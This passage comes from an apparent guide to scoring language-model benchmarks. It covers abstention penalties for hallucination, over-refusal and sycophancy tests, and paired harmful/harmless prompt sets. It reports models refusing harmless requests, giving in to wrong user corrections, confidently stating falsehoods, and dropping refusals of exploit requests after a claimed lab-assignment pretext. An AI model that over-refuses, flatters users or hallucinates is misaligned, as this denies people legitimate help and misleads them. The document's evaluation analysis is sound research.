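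At t = 0.5, both models score below a model that always abstains, even though each got more than a fifth of the questions right. Negative scores like these give developers a poor incentive, because a model can improve its score by abstaining at random. Withholding half of its answers, for example, halves the loss.

### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI's post announced a research paper that *Nature* later published in revised form as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In the revised version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring by accuracy is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the share of arbitrary facts it gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear only once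 in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach it to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" might therefore score lower than a reply with false statements.

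Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. They call this an open rubric. The question alone doesn't show how cautious a model should be, and the right amount of caution varies. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They would add the rule to existing benchmarks because developers pay more attention to the main leaderboards than to specialized hallucination tests.

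Their preferred wording offers a reward of t for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The incentives are the same as with the penalty, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty scale. But when t = 0.75, a model that always abstains scores 0.75 on the reward scale. Benchmark developers who use this wording should convert the results to the penalty scale before publishing them, or a model that never answers will appear to do well.

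In a case study, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check. With the check, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the average points per question.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
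| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason not to use it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such checks.

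The table gives clearer evidence for using a penalty than for stating it in the prompt. A penalty of 1 made the check worthwhile for all four models even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. The gains in the "accuracy, rule stated" column come from a different procedure, in which the prompt told models never to abstain and the check chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. Stating the rule did help the unassisted models, particularly Grok 4, whose score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

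Stating the rule also makes accuracy a fairer comparison of knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with the ordinary prompt, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score under the ordinary prompt came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

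### Do models follow the stated threshold?

The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 0.9. They may have compared their confidence with the threshold, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a high abstention rate can have another cause.

Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters), using checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages of each model's training. The main test had 1,000 short factual questions and used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. At t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, averaging between −0.23 and −1.08 points per question.

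Moon then tested 500 of the questions with an added line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line present, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often.

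The line also raised the average score at t = 0.75 to slightly above zero, about 0.03 points per question, because the checkpoints answered only 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. A tester who saw only this score and the abstention rate might conclude that the checkpoints had understood the stakes.

The checkpoints' 93% abstention at t = 0.5 leaves little room for an increase, and it would be consistent with the rule if their confidence in nearly all their answers was below 50%. But Moon found the same insensitivity in four other models that had plenty of room to abstain more. These models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line present, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

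Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the line, the checkpoints sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. A model that follows the rule should not do this if its confidence in its answers is fixed. These reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. The threshold could have changed a model's confidence, but the rule is not meant to have that effect.

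In another experiment, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The checkpoint only had to compare that probability with the threshold, without estimating its own confidence. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on real questions rose by only about 3 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

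### Who counts as abstaining?

Some of Moon's results depend on what counts as an abstention. The main grader was a language model that judged whether a reply contained an answer. A simpler rule counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". Without the "I abstain" line, the main grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these had no such phrase in the first sentence. Nearly all the abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 lacked one there.

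The choice of grader affected two of the study's main tests. Under the main grader, checkpoints were on average 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold. Under the simple rule, they were on average 3 points less likely to. All 12 checkpoints scored lower than a policy of always abstaining under either grader, so that result is more reliable.

Moon also compared both graders with human labels (adjudicated with the help of another language model) on 240 random replies. The main grader matched 97% of the labels and the simple rule matched 84%. This is good reason to trust the main grader more, but a benchmark should still publish its definition of abstention and check close results with a second grader. A model that rambles without answering should not score better just because the grader counts rambling as abstention.

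### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can enforce a threshold outside the model. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and released the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold t. The checkpoints then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At t = 0.5, they scored 0.13 points per question more than with the "I abstain" line, but at 0.75 there was no clear difference.

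This method depends on suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the average score at t = 0.75 fell below the score for always abstaining.

Moon's main attempt to train a model to follow the threshold worked less well. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding a request to reply in a few words raised that figure above 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request again made it answer nearly all of them.

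These results weaken the claim that a stated threshold tests whether a model can adjust its caution, but they don't undermine the scoring rule itself. Always abstaining still earns 0, whether or not a model can use the threshold, and a model that ignores the threshold will usually lose points. To support the claim about caution, benchmark designers need to ask the same questions at several thresholds, report how each decision changes, and check that the answers models withhold are the ones most likely to be wrong.

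Nobody has yet run Moon's full set of tests on the largest models. The largest models Moon tested had 32 billion parameters, and one of them scored 0.33 at t = 0.75 while its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. Moon reports that in the earlier case study, the four leading models became more cautious, but not enough, scoring between −0.05 and −0.31 at t = 0.75 and between −1.01 and −1.50 at t = 0.9. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds, but abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. It is still unknown whether the leading models' decisions on individual questions are consistent across thresholds, or whether an "I abstain" line would outweigh the threshold's effect on them too.

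### The AA-Omniscience Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built a leaderboard around a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their Omniscience Index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/(all questions).

This is the abstention rule with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. Partially correct answers, such as "25" when the question requires one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, earn 0, as abstentions do. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty.

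At the benchmark's launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

It is awkward that a model that always abstains would rank fourth, but the index gives it no credit. The ranking reflects a judgement that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which many users won't share. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The published rates imply that Claude answered about 31% of questions wrongly, Grok 4 39% and GPT-5 49%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were one third of a point instead of 1, Claude and Grok 4 would be roughly level at 26 points, and GPT-5 would have about 23. Publishing the index at two or three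 penalties would let readers choose the one that best matches how much harm wrong answers do them.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get fully right. A model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0%, so this rate can't be used to rank models by itself. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, but its index was about −6 because it was right on only 16% of questions and wrong on about 22%.

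### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that scores based on a single reply ignore how a model divides its belief among the options. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 40%. One gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the other gives 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". Burns considers the second model more trustworthy, and proposes the Distributional Correctness Score:

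(c − w)(1 − d),

where c is the probability on the correct option, w is the total on wrong options and d is the probability on "I don't know". (Designers can also give c and w different weights.) Because c, w and d add up to 1, 1 − d equals c + w, and the score simplifies to c² − w². The first model therefore scores 0.40² − 0.59² = −0.19 and the second scores 0.40² − 0.21² = 0.12.

A model that puts everything on "I don't know" scores 0, and no trivial policy can average more than 0 unless one option is correct more than half the time. The same condition applies to the abstention rule with t = 0.5. The score isn't equitable, because a model that always puts everything on "C" averages −0.36 if "C" is correct for 32% of questions.

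The score isn't proper either, which Burns says is intentional. A model that assigns 60% probability to one option and 40% to another has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports those probabilities, but 0.20 if it reports 100% for the more likely option. If no option has a probability above 50%, the model gets its highest expected score by reporting 100% for "I don't know". A model tuned for a high score would therefore behave as it would under the abstention rule with t = 0.5, and its answers would lose the detail that Burns wants to measure.

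Burns's defence is that factual questions have settled answers, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. The answers are settled, but the model can still be uncertain about them, and a user deciding whether to check an answer needs an honest probability. The score is more useful for examining models that haven't been trained on it.

Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters. On six of the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero, which Burns interprets as a tendency to hallucinate. The number of options partly explains these scores. A model that spreads its belief evenly over k options, with none on "I don't know", scores 2/k − 1, which is 0 for two options, −0.5 for four and −0.8 for ten. The benchmarks with negative scores mostly have four or more options, while average scores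 on the four two-option benchmarks were nearly all zero or slightly above.

### Questions with no valid answer

The abstention rule assumes that each question has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it. Some questions have none, and the right response is to say so. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, asked 12 models for calculations about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the stated load would collapse the beam or the stated speed would burst the disk, so the requested result didn't exist.

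In one version of the test, the prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve", which is the abstention rule with t = 0.9. "Cannot solve" earns 0 whether the model gives it because the beam would collapse or because the calculation is too hard, and it also earns 0 on solvable problems. The rule therefore scores abstaining above a wrong answer but gives no extra credit for identifying a flawed question.

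Results from the ordinary prompt, which didn't mention points, show how badly this rule can measure detection. Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 20 valid beam problems and rejected 15 of the 20 impossible ones. If a rejection counts as a "yes", it had a hit rate of 0.75 and no false alarms, which gives a Peirce score of 0.75. Under the points rule, it would have earned 20 points for the valid problems and lost 45 for the five flaws it missed, an average of −0.63. A model that replied "cannot solve" to every problem would have scored higher under the points rule, even though its Peirce score would be 0.

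Stating the points rule in the prompt had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5, and Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither had any false alarms. Only the Opus 4.8 result remained statistically significant after Yang and Wang corrected for multiple comparisons. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 valid beam problems. Even if it also rejected every impossible beam problem, its Peirce score would be only 0.20, compared with 0.35 under the ordinary prompt. Yang and Wang point out that the prompt also reminds models that they may decline. As in Moon's experiments, this reminder could account for some of the change.

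Some models can detect flaws that they don't act on. In a further experiment with new designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible problems when asked for a full answer. In 10 of those replies, it stated that the load or speed was over the limit but still marked the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could withstand the stated load or speed, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 valid ones. A test that scored only full answers would have underestimated its ability to recognize the flaws.

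A benchmark with flawed questions should therefore offer "this has no valid answer" and "I don't know" as separate replies. "No valid answer" can be scored like any other answer, earning 1 point on a flawed question and −t/(1 − t) on a valid one, while "I don't know" scores 0 on every question. A model that calls every question flawed then gets no credit as long as the share of flawed questions is at most t. With half of the questions flawed and t = 0.9, it would average 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points per question. Also reporting the Peirce score for "no valid answer" would show how well the model tells flawed questions from valid ones, using a measure that does not depend on the size of the penalty.

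## Refusal and sycophancy tests

Many safety tests give a model a list of harmful requests and report the share it refuses, so a model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything gets a perfect score. Tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often have the opposite fault. *aiXamine* (2025), a paper about a platform for testing models, calculates an over-refusal score from harmless prompts alone, so a model that never refuses gets full marks.

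Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, can also reward a constant policy. A tester asks a question and, once the model answers correctly, sends a scripted objection. If the objection is always wrong, a model that never changes its answers passes, even though it would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake.

Each of these tests contains only one kind of item. A list of harmful requests gives a hit rate (H) but no false-alarm rate (F), so the tester can't calculate H − F or tell constant refusal from good judgement.

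### 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones

Suppose a test contains 200 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 800 harmless ones, which it should answer. In the table, a refusal counts as a "yes".

| Policy | Accuracy | F1 | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 20% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Never refuse | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse 180 harmful and 80 harmless requests | 90% | 0.78 | 0.8 |

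When 80% of requests are harmless, a model that never refuses has 80% accuracy, only ten points below a model that makes the right choice 90% of the time. Always refusing gets a low F1 score here only because harmful requests are the minority. With 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, always refusing would get an F1 of 0.89, and a model that is right on 90% of each kind would get 0.94.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and their successors

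XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on applying safety policies, explains that the contrasts test whether a system responds to intent or to keywords. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to "kill" a computer process, which means to stop a program. A filter that refuses every prompt containing "kill" will refuse both this prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so it gains nothing on H − F from the pair.

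OR-Bench is much larger and less balanced. *ORFuzz* (2025), a paper on finding over-refusals, reports that OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. A model that never refused would score 99.3% accuracy on the pooled prompts. The toxic prompts are useful only if the tester reports the refusal rate on them separately.

Scoring responses to both safe and unsafe prompts shows whether a change has made a model more discerning or only more cautious. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, added a safety prompt to a model and tested it on XSTest. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. Because refusals of unsafe prompts rose more, the Peirce score increased from 0.458 to 0.545. If the model had reached the same refusal rate on safe prompts by declining extra prompts at random, it would have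 refused only about 64% of the unsafe ones.

Newer tests often pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one. FORTRESS does this for 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts the design to South Korea, for instance by replacing an American test site with a Korean one. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest are also paired sets, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses both to study where in a model refusals originate.

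Some developers now publish results for both harmful and harmless prompts. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives FORTRESS scores for the model with and without a system message, which contains standing instructions that precede the user's request. With the message, the model scored 67.0 for safety on the adversarial prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless ones. Without it, the scores were 55.4 and 97.4. The message raised safety by 11.6 points and lowered helpfulness by 1.0, so it didn't simply make the model refuse more of everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, also lists refusal of harmful prompts, compliance with harmless ones and resistance to sycophancy as separate measures.

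A constant policy can still score well on paired prompts if the two halves are graded for different things. FORTRESS uses a rubric for each adversarial prompt to check how much harmful material a reply contains, but it scores the paired harmless prompts for over-refusal. Suppose a model answers everything with "There are several factors to consider here," which contains nothing harmful and doesn't decline the request. If the grader checks the harmless half only for refusals, the model gets full marks on both halves. Testers can prevent this by requiring a useful answer to each harmless prompt, or by labelling replies as refusals or answers in the same way on both halves.

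### Refusal rates on biology prompts

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) extended the pairs to triples in *RefusalBench*. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, targeting a harmless human protein, a protein from a riskier organism, or one from a dangerous organism or toxin. They asked 19 models each question five times and calculated Youden's J, another name for the Peirce score, as the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for the harmless ones.

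Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The model that refused most often, Kimi K2.6, declined about 95% of all requests. Since a third of the requests had harmless targets, it must have refused at least about 85% of those, so its J can't be much above 0.15. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, Kimi and Grok both refused in all 75 trials, so a test using only those prompts would have ranked them equal.

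Weidener and colleagues also report that J was 65% lower in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dangerous targets. The extra refusals were of harmless requests, so a test containing only dangerous requests would not have shown this change.

The dangerous versions in the main test, however, are legitimate research tasks, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin. J therefore measures whether a model treats dangerous targets differently, and people may disagree about whether it should. A model that answers everything gets a J of 0, which could mean that it was designed to help researchers or that it can't recognize danger. The 15 extra prompts help distinguish these explanations. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused in only one of the 75 trials, so their low refusal rates on the main test are poor evidence of careful judgement.

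### Errors in the key and in the grading

The answer key can also be wrong. *DDOR* (2026), another paper on over-refusal, reports that the hardest part of OR-Bench includes a question about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records and labels it harmless. If a test contains only prompts labeled harmless, a model must answer such mislabeled requests to get full marks. On a test with both harmful and harmless prompts, these errors lower a careful model's score, but constant policies still get a Peirce score of 0.

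Graders disagree more about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, used two language models as graders. The over-refusal rates from the two graders had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One grader found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help 0.11% of the time, and the other found a rate ten times as high. Both rates are so low that the difference would hardly change a Peirce score, but it would matter a great deal to someone choosing the safest of several models that seldom give harmful help.

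### When the source can't support an answer

A model may also need to refuse because the documents it was given don't contain a reliable answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in more than 30 models with *RefusalBench*, a different benchmark with the same name. They started with questions that a supplied text could answer, then altered the question or the text in one of 176 ways. For instance, an altered text might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.

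Each kind of alteration has three levels. At the lowest level, a careful reader can still work out the answer, so the model should give it. At the two higher levels, the model should refuse and choose a code for the reason, such as contradictory or missing information. The single-document version contains 1,600 items based on 100 questions that every leading model tested had answered correctly in their original form. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample of 180 altered items.

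One of the benchmark's measures is an F1 score for detecting when to refuse. If two-thirds of the items call for refusal, a model that always refuses scores 2 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.80.

Muhamed and colleagues describe the items as balanced across the three levels, which would give this two-thirds share. But the refusal rates they report for GPT-4o imply a share of about 78%, which would raise the F1 for always refusing to 0.88. The table gives F1 for both shares, calculated from the published error rates.

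| | Wrongly refused | Wrongly answered | F1 if 67% call for refusal | F1 if 78% do | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The first percentage in each row is a share of the answerable items, and the second is a share of the items that call for refusal. o4-mini distinguishes the two kinds of items much better than GPT-4o does, but their F1 scores are nearly the same when 67% of the items call for refusal. When 78% do, o4-mini has a lower F1 score than a policy of always refusing.

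Muhamed and colleagues recognize that GPT-4o's high F1 comes from extreme caution. Their main measure is instead the average of accuracy on answers and accuracy on refusals, and a refusal counts as correct only if the model gives the right reason. A model that always refused for "missing information" would get about one-sixth of the refusals right and none of the answers, for an average of about 8%, which is far less credit than F1 gives a constant policy. The highest score was 65.3%, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

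Researchers sometimes need to separate this kind of refusal from refusal for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) does so with 269 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it lacks the knowledge and another because answering would be unsafe. Each of these is paired with a similar prompt that the model should answer.

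### Sycophancy when the user may be right

A sycophancy test needs items where the user is right and items where the user is wrong. The score can then be the share of right corrections that the model accepts minus the share of wrong corrections that it accepts. A model that always gives in or never gives in scores 0.

The benchmark SycEval records changes from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right, but its headline figure adds them together. *PARROT* (2025), a paper about another sycophancy benchmark, reports that the overall rate of "sycophancy" in SycEval was about 58%, and that most of the changes were from wrong to right. A model that corrected all its mistakes when challenged would therefore have appeared more sycophantic than one that ignored every correction.

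*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval and reported separately how models responded to wrong and right answers proposed by the user. For each model, the user proposed a wrong answer to 42 multiple-choice questions the model had answered correctly, and the right answer to 40 it had got wrong. The table shows how often two small models adopted the user's answer over 20 attempts at each question.

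| Model and timing of the user's claim | User wrong | User right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, after the model answers | 43.5% | 77.8% | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before the model answers | 24.6% | 83.1% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, after the model answers | 1.0% | 42.4% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, before the model answers | 6.9% | 79.9% | 0.73 |

On a test where the user was always wrong, Qwen3-4B would have scored 99% when challenged after it had answered. But it also rejected more than half of the user's corrections when they were right. Qwen2.5-3B accepted far more corrections, both right and wrong, and its difference score was only slightly lower (0.34 versus 0.41). With about 40 questions of each kind, that gap is too small to rank the two models.

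The wording of the challenge also affects the result. In SycEval's mildest challenge after an answer, the user says the model is wrong but doesn't propose another answer. With that wording, only 12.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 13.8% of Qwen3-4B's moved to the right answer, partly because the models had to find it themselves. Gupta and colleagues conclude that SycEval's comparison of early and late challenges partly measures whether the user names an answer. They didn't test the largest models.

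Training on one kind of item can teach a model the corresponding constant policy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment, following earlier work by Azarbal and others, in which a model learned from conversations about greatest common divisors where the user's answer was always correct. The model learned to confirm users' answers even when they were wrong. The researchers therefore tested it separately with correct answers from users, wrong answers, and no suggested answer. The last test shows whether the model can do the arithmetic.

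### Asking from both sides

When a question has no agreed answer, a tester can ask it twice, with the user taking opposite positions. The "mirroring" test in Syco-bench works this way. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of how to reduce sycophancy, explains that a larger difference between the model's two positions indicates more mirroring. A model that always agrees will do badly, but one that always replies "both sides have a point" will get a perfect score, so the test needs to be paired with one that rewards informative replies. Syco-bench also tests whether a model accepts delusional statements, but a model that always disagrees would pass that test.

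A two-sided test with an answer key can give all these policies no credit if its designer balances the answers as well as the users' positions. Suppose a test has 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and each claim appears twice, once from a user who believes it and once from a user who doubts it. The user is right exactly half the time, so always agreeing and always disagreeing both score 0. But a model that calls every claim true agrees with 80% of the right users and 20% of the wrong ones, so it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that ignores users' opinions and correctly judges 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones gets the same score. Using equal numbers of true and false claims, or giving the two kinds equal total weight, reduces the score for "always true" to 0.

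Several such tests may still not measure one general trait. *PARROT* reports that correlations between the tests in Syco-bench are below 0.3, so a low score on one test is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

### Shortcuts that pairs leave open

A system can pass a paired test without judging harm if the harmful and harmless prompts differ in some obvious way. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of safety instructions, reports that models almost never refuse harmless prompts with explicitly protective wording, such as requests for measures to prevent a crime. The researchers therefore wrote harmless prompts that used the same sensitive words as the matching harmful prompts and contained no reassuring phrases. Models refused about 18–20% of these.

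Combining separate collections carries a similar risk. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tests models on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and FORTRESS and on harmless ones from five other sets, including FalseReject, PHTest and ORFuzzSet. Many of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. If the harmless sets contain few disguised requests, a filter that refuses anything written like a jailbreak could score well without assessing what the user wants.

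Designers can remove some of these clues. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that mention the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. It also compares refusal rates for prompts of different lengths. Weidener and colleagues checked that their three versions didn't differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one version. The target's name still differs between versions, though, and they assigned the risk levels from official lists of organisms and toxins, so a program that looked up each name in those lists could get a perfect J without using the rest of the request.

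It helps to run such a program and publish its score, as Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) did for cybersecurity requests in *CyberDualEval*. For each of 430 software vulnerabilities, they made three separate requests, asking a model to explain the flaw, demonstrate it and turn it into a working attack. They counted all the explanations as safe and all the attacks as risky. Three experts rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to a usable attack, which made 157 safe and 273 risky. The benchmark's main measure, refusal quality, is the Peirce score, which adds the share of safe requests that a model accepts to the share of risky ones that it refuses, then subtracts 1.

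A rule that accepts all requests for explanations and no others has a refusal quality of 0.733, because it accepts 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuses all 703 risky ones. None of the ten models scored higher. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724, and followed the same rule except that it refused five requests for explanations.

The demonstrations alone are a better test of whether models can judge risk, because they are all the same type of request. Five models refused every demonstration, which gives a Peirce score of 0. The best score was only 0.09, for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored −0.17 because it refused the safer demonstrations more often than the riskier ones. The experts' ratings aren't perfect, but 82% of pairs of ratings agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky. The high overall scores come from distinguishing types of request, much as a pooled score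 can come from distinguishing subsets. Request type is a sensible basis for a safety policy, since a working attack is usually more dangerous than an explanation, but distinguishing types isn't evidence that a model can assess individual requests.

Testers can also add the same irrelevant detail to both the safe and the risky requests. When Saebo and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, a claim that the user was doing a lab assignment cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%, without changing how many safe requests the model accepted. The same claim lowered the share of safe requests that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted from 53.4% to 37.0%, though the model still refused every risky one. An attacker can make this claim as easily as a student can, so it shouldn't have had either effect.

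### One score for two errors

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same refusal quality, 0.555 and 0.554, but they made different errors. Sol refused every risky request and many safe ones, while Opus accepted more of both. Opus succeeded at 21.6% of the risky requests for which Saebo and colleagues could check the work, and Sol succeeded at none.

The single score is still the right check for constant policies, but a reader choosing a model also needs the two rates behind it. Neither rate measures whether the model succeeded at the requests it accepted, which requires checking the work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests, but it succeeded at 78.1% of the accepted requests that Saebo and colleagues could check, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. A vague reply that avoided refusing would get no credit on this measure.

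Separate rates for abandoning right answers and accepting right corrections matter for sycophancy too. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to answer concisely out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of giving in by 5.1 percentage points. Nearly all the change came from the model abandoning fewer right answers, 42.8% instead of 54.7%. It accepted right corrections about as often as before.

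Even two rates can fail to show partial help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often gave incomplete, hedged answers about the most dangerous targets. A test that recorded only refusals would count these as full answers. The scoring matrices for ordered categories are one way to score partial help separately.

### When one error is worse

With 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones, the Peirce score penalizes answering one harmful request as much as refusing four harmless ones. In *CyberDualEval*, where most requests are risky, it penalizes helping with a risky request slightly less than refusing a safe one, a weighting few people would choose for a safety policy.

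A designer who thinks a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal can weight the errors that way instead. The model that refuses 180 harmful and 80 harmless requests then has a total penalty of 20 × 20 + 80 = 480. A more cautious model that refuses 198 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones has a penalty of 2 × 20 + 400 = 440. Always refusing has a penalty of 800, which is lower than that of never refusing, so it is the policy that scores zero. The cautious model scores 0.45 and the other scores 0.40, although their Peirce scores are 0.49 and 0.80. The cautious model scores higher when a harmful answer is more than about 18 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

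The designer has to decide which requests belong in each half, whatever penalties the scoring rule assigns to errors. Saebo and colleagues let users change which demonstrations count as safe or risky. The simple rule that accepts only explanations scores 1 if all demonstrations count as risky and 0.5 if they all count as safe. Always refusing and never refusing score 0 under any classification, but the ranking of the other policies depends on what the designer considers harmful.

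## Agent tasks and answers graded by a model

A language-model agent can change bookings, edit files or update orders, so testers often judge it by comparing the final state of a database or computer with the state a correct agent would have left. If a correct agent would have changed nothing, an agent that does nothing also leaves the right state.

### The refund that should be denied

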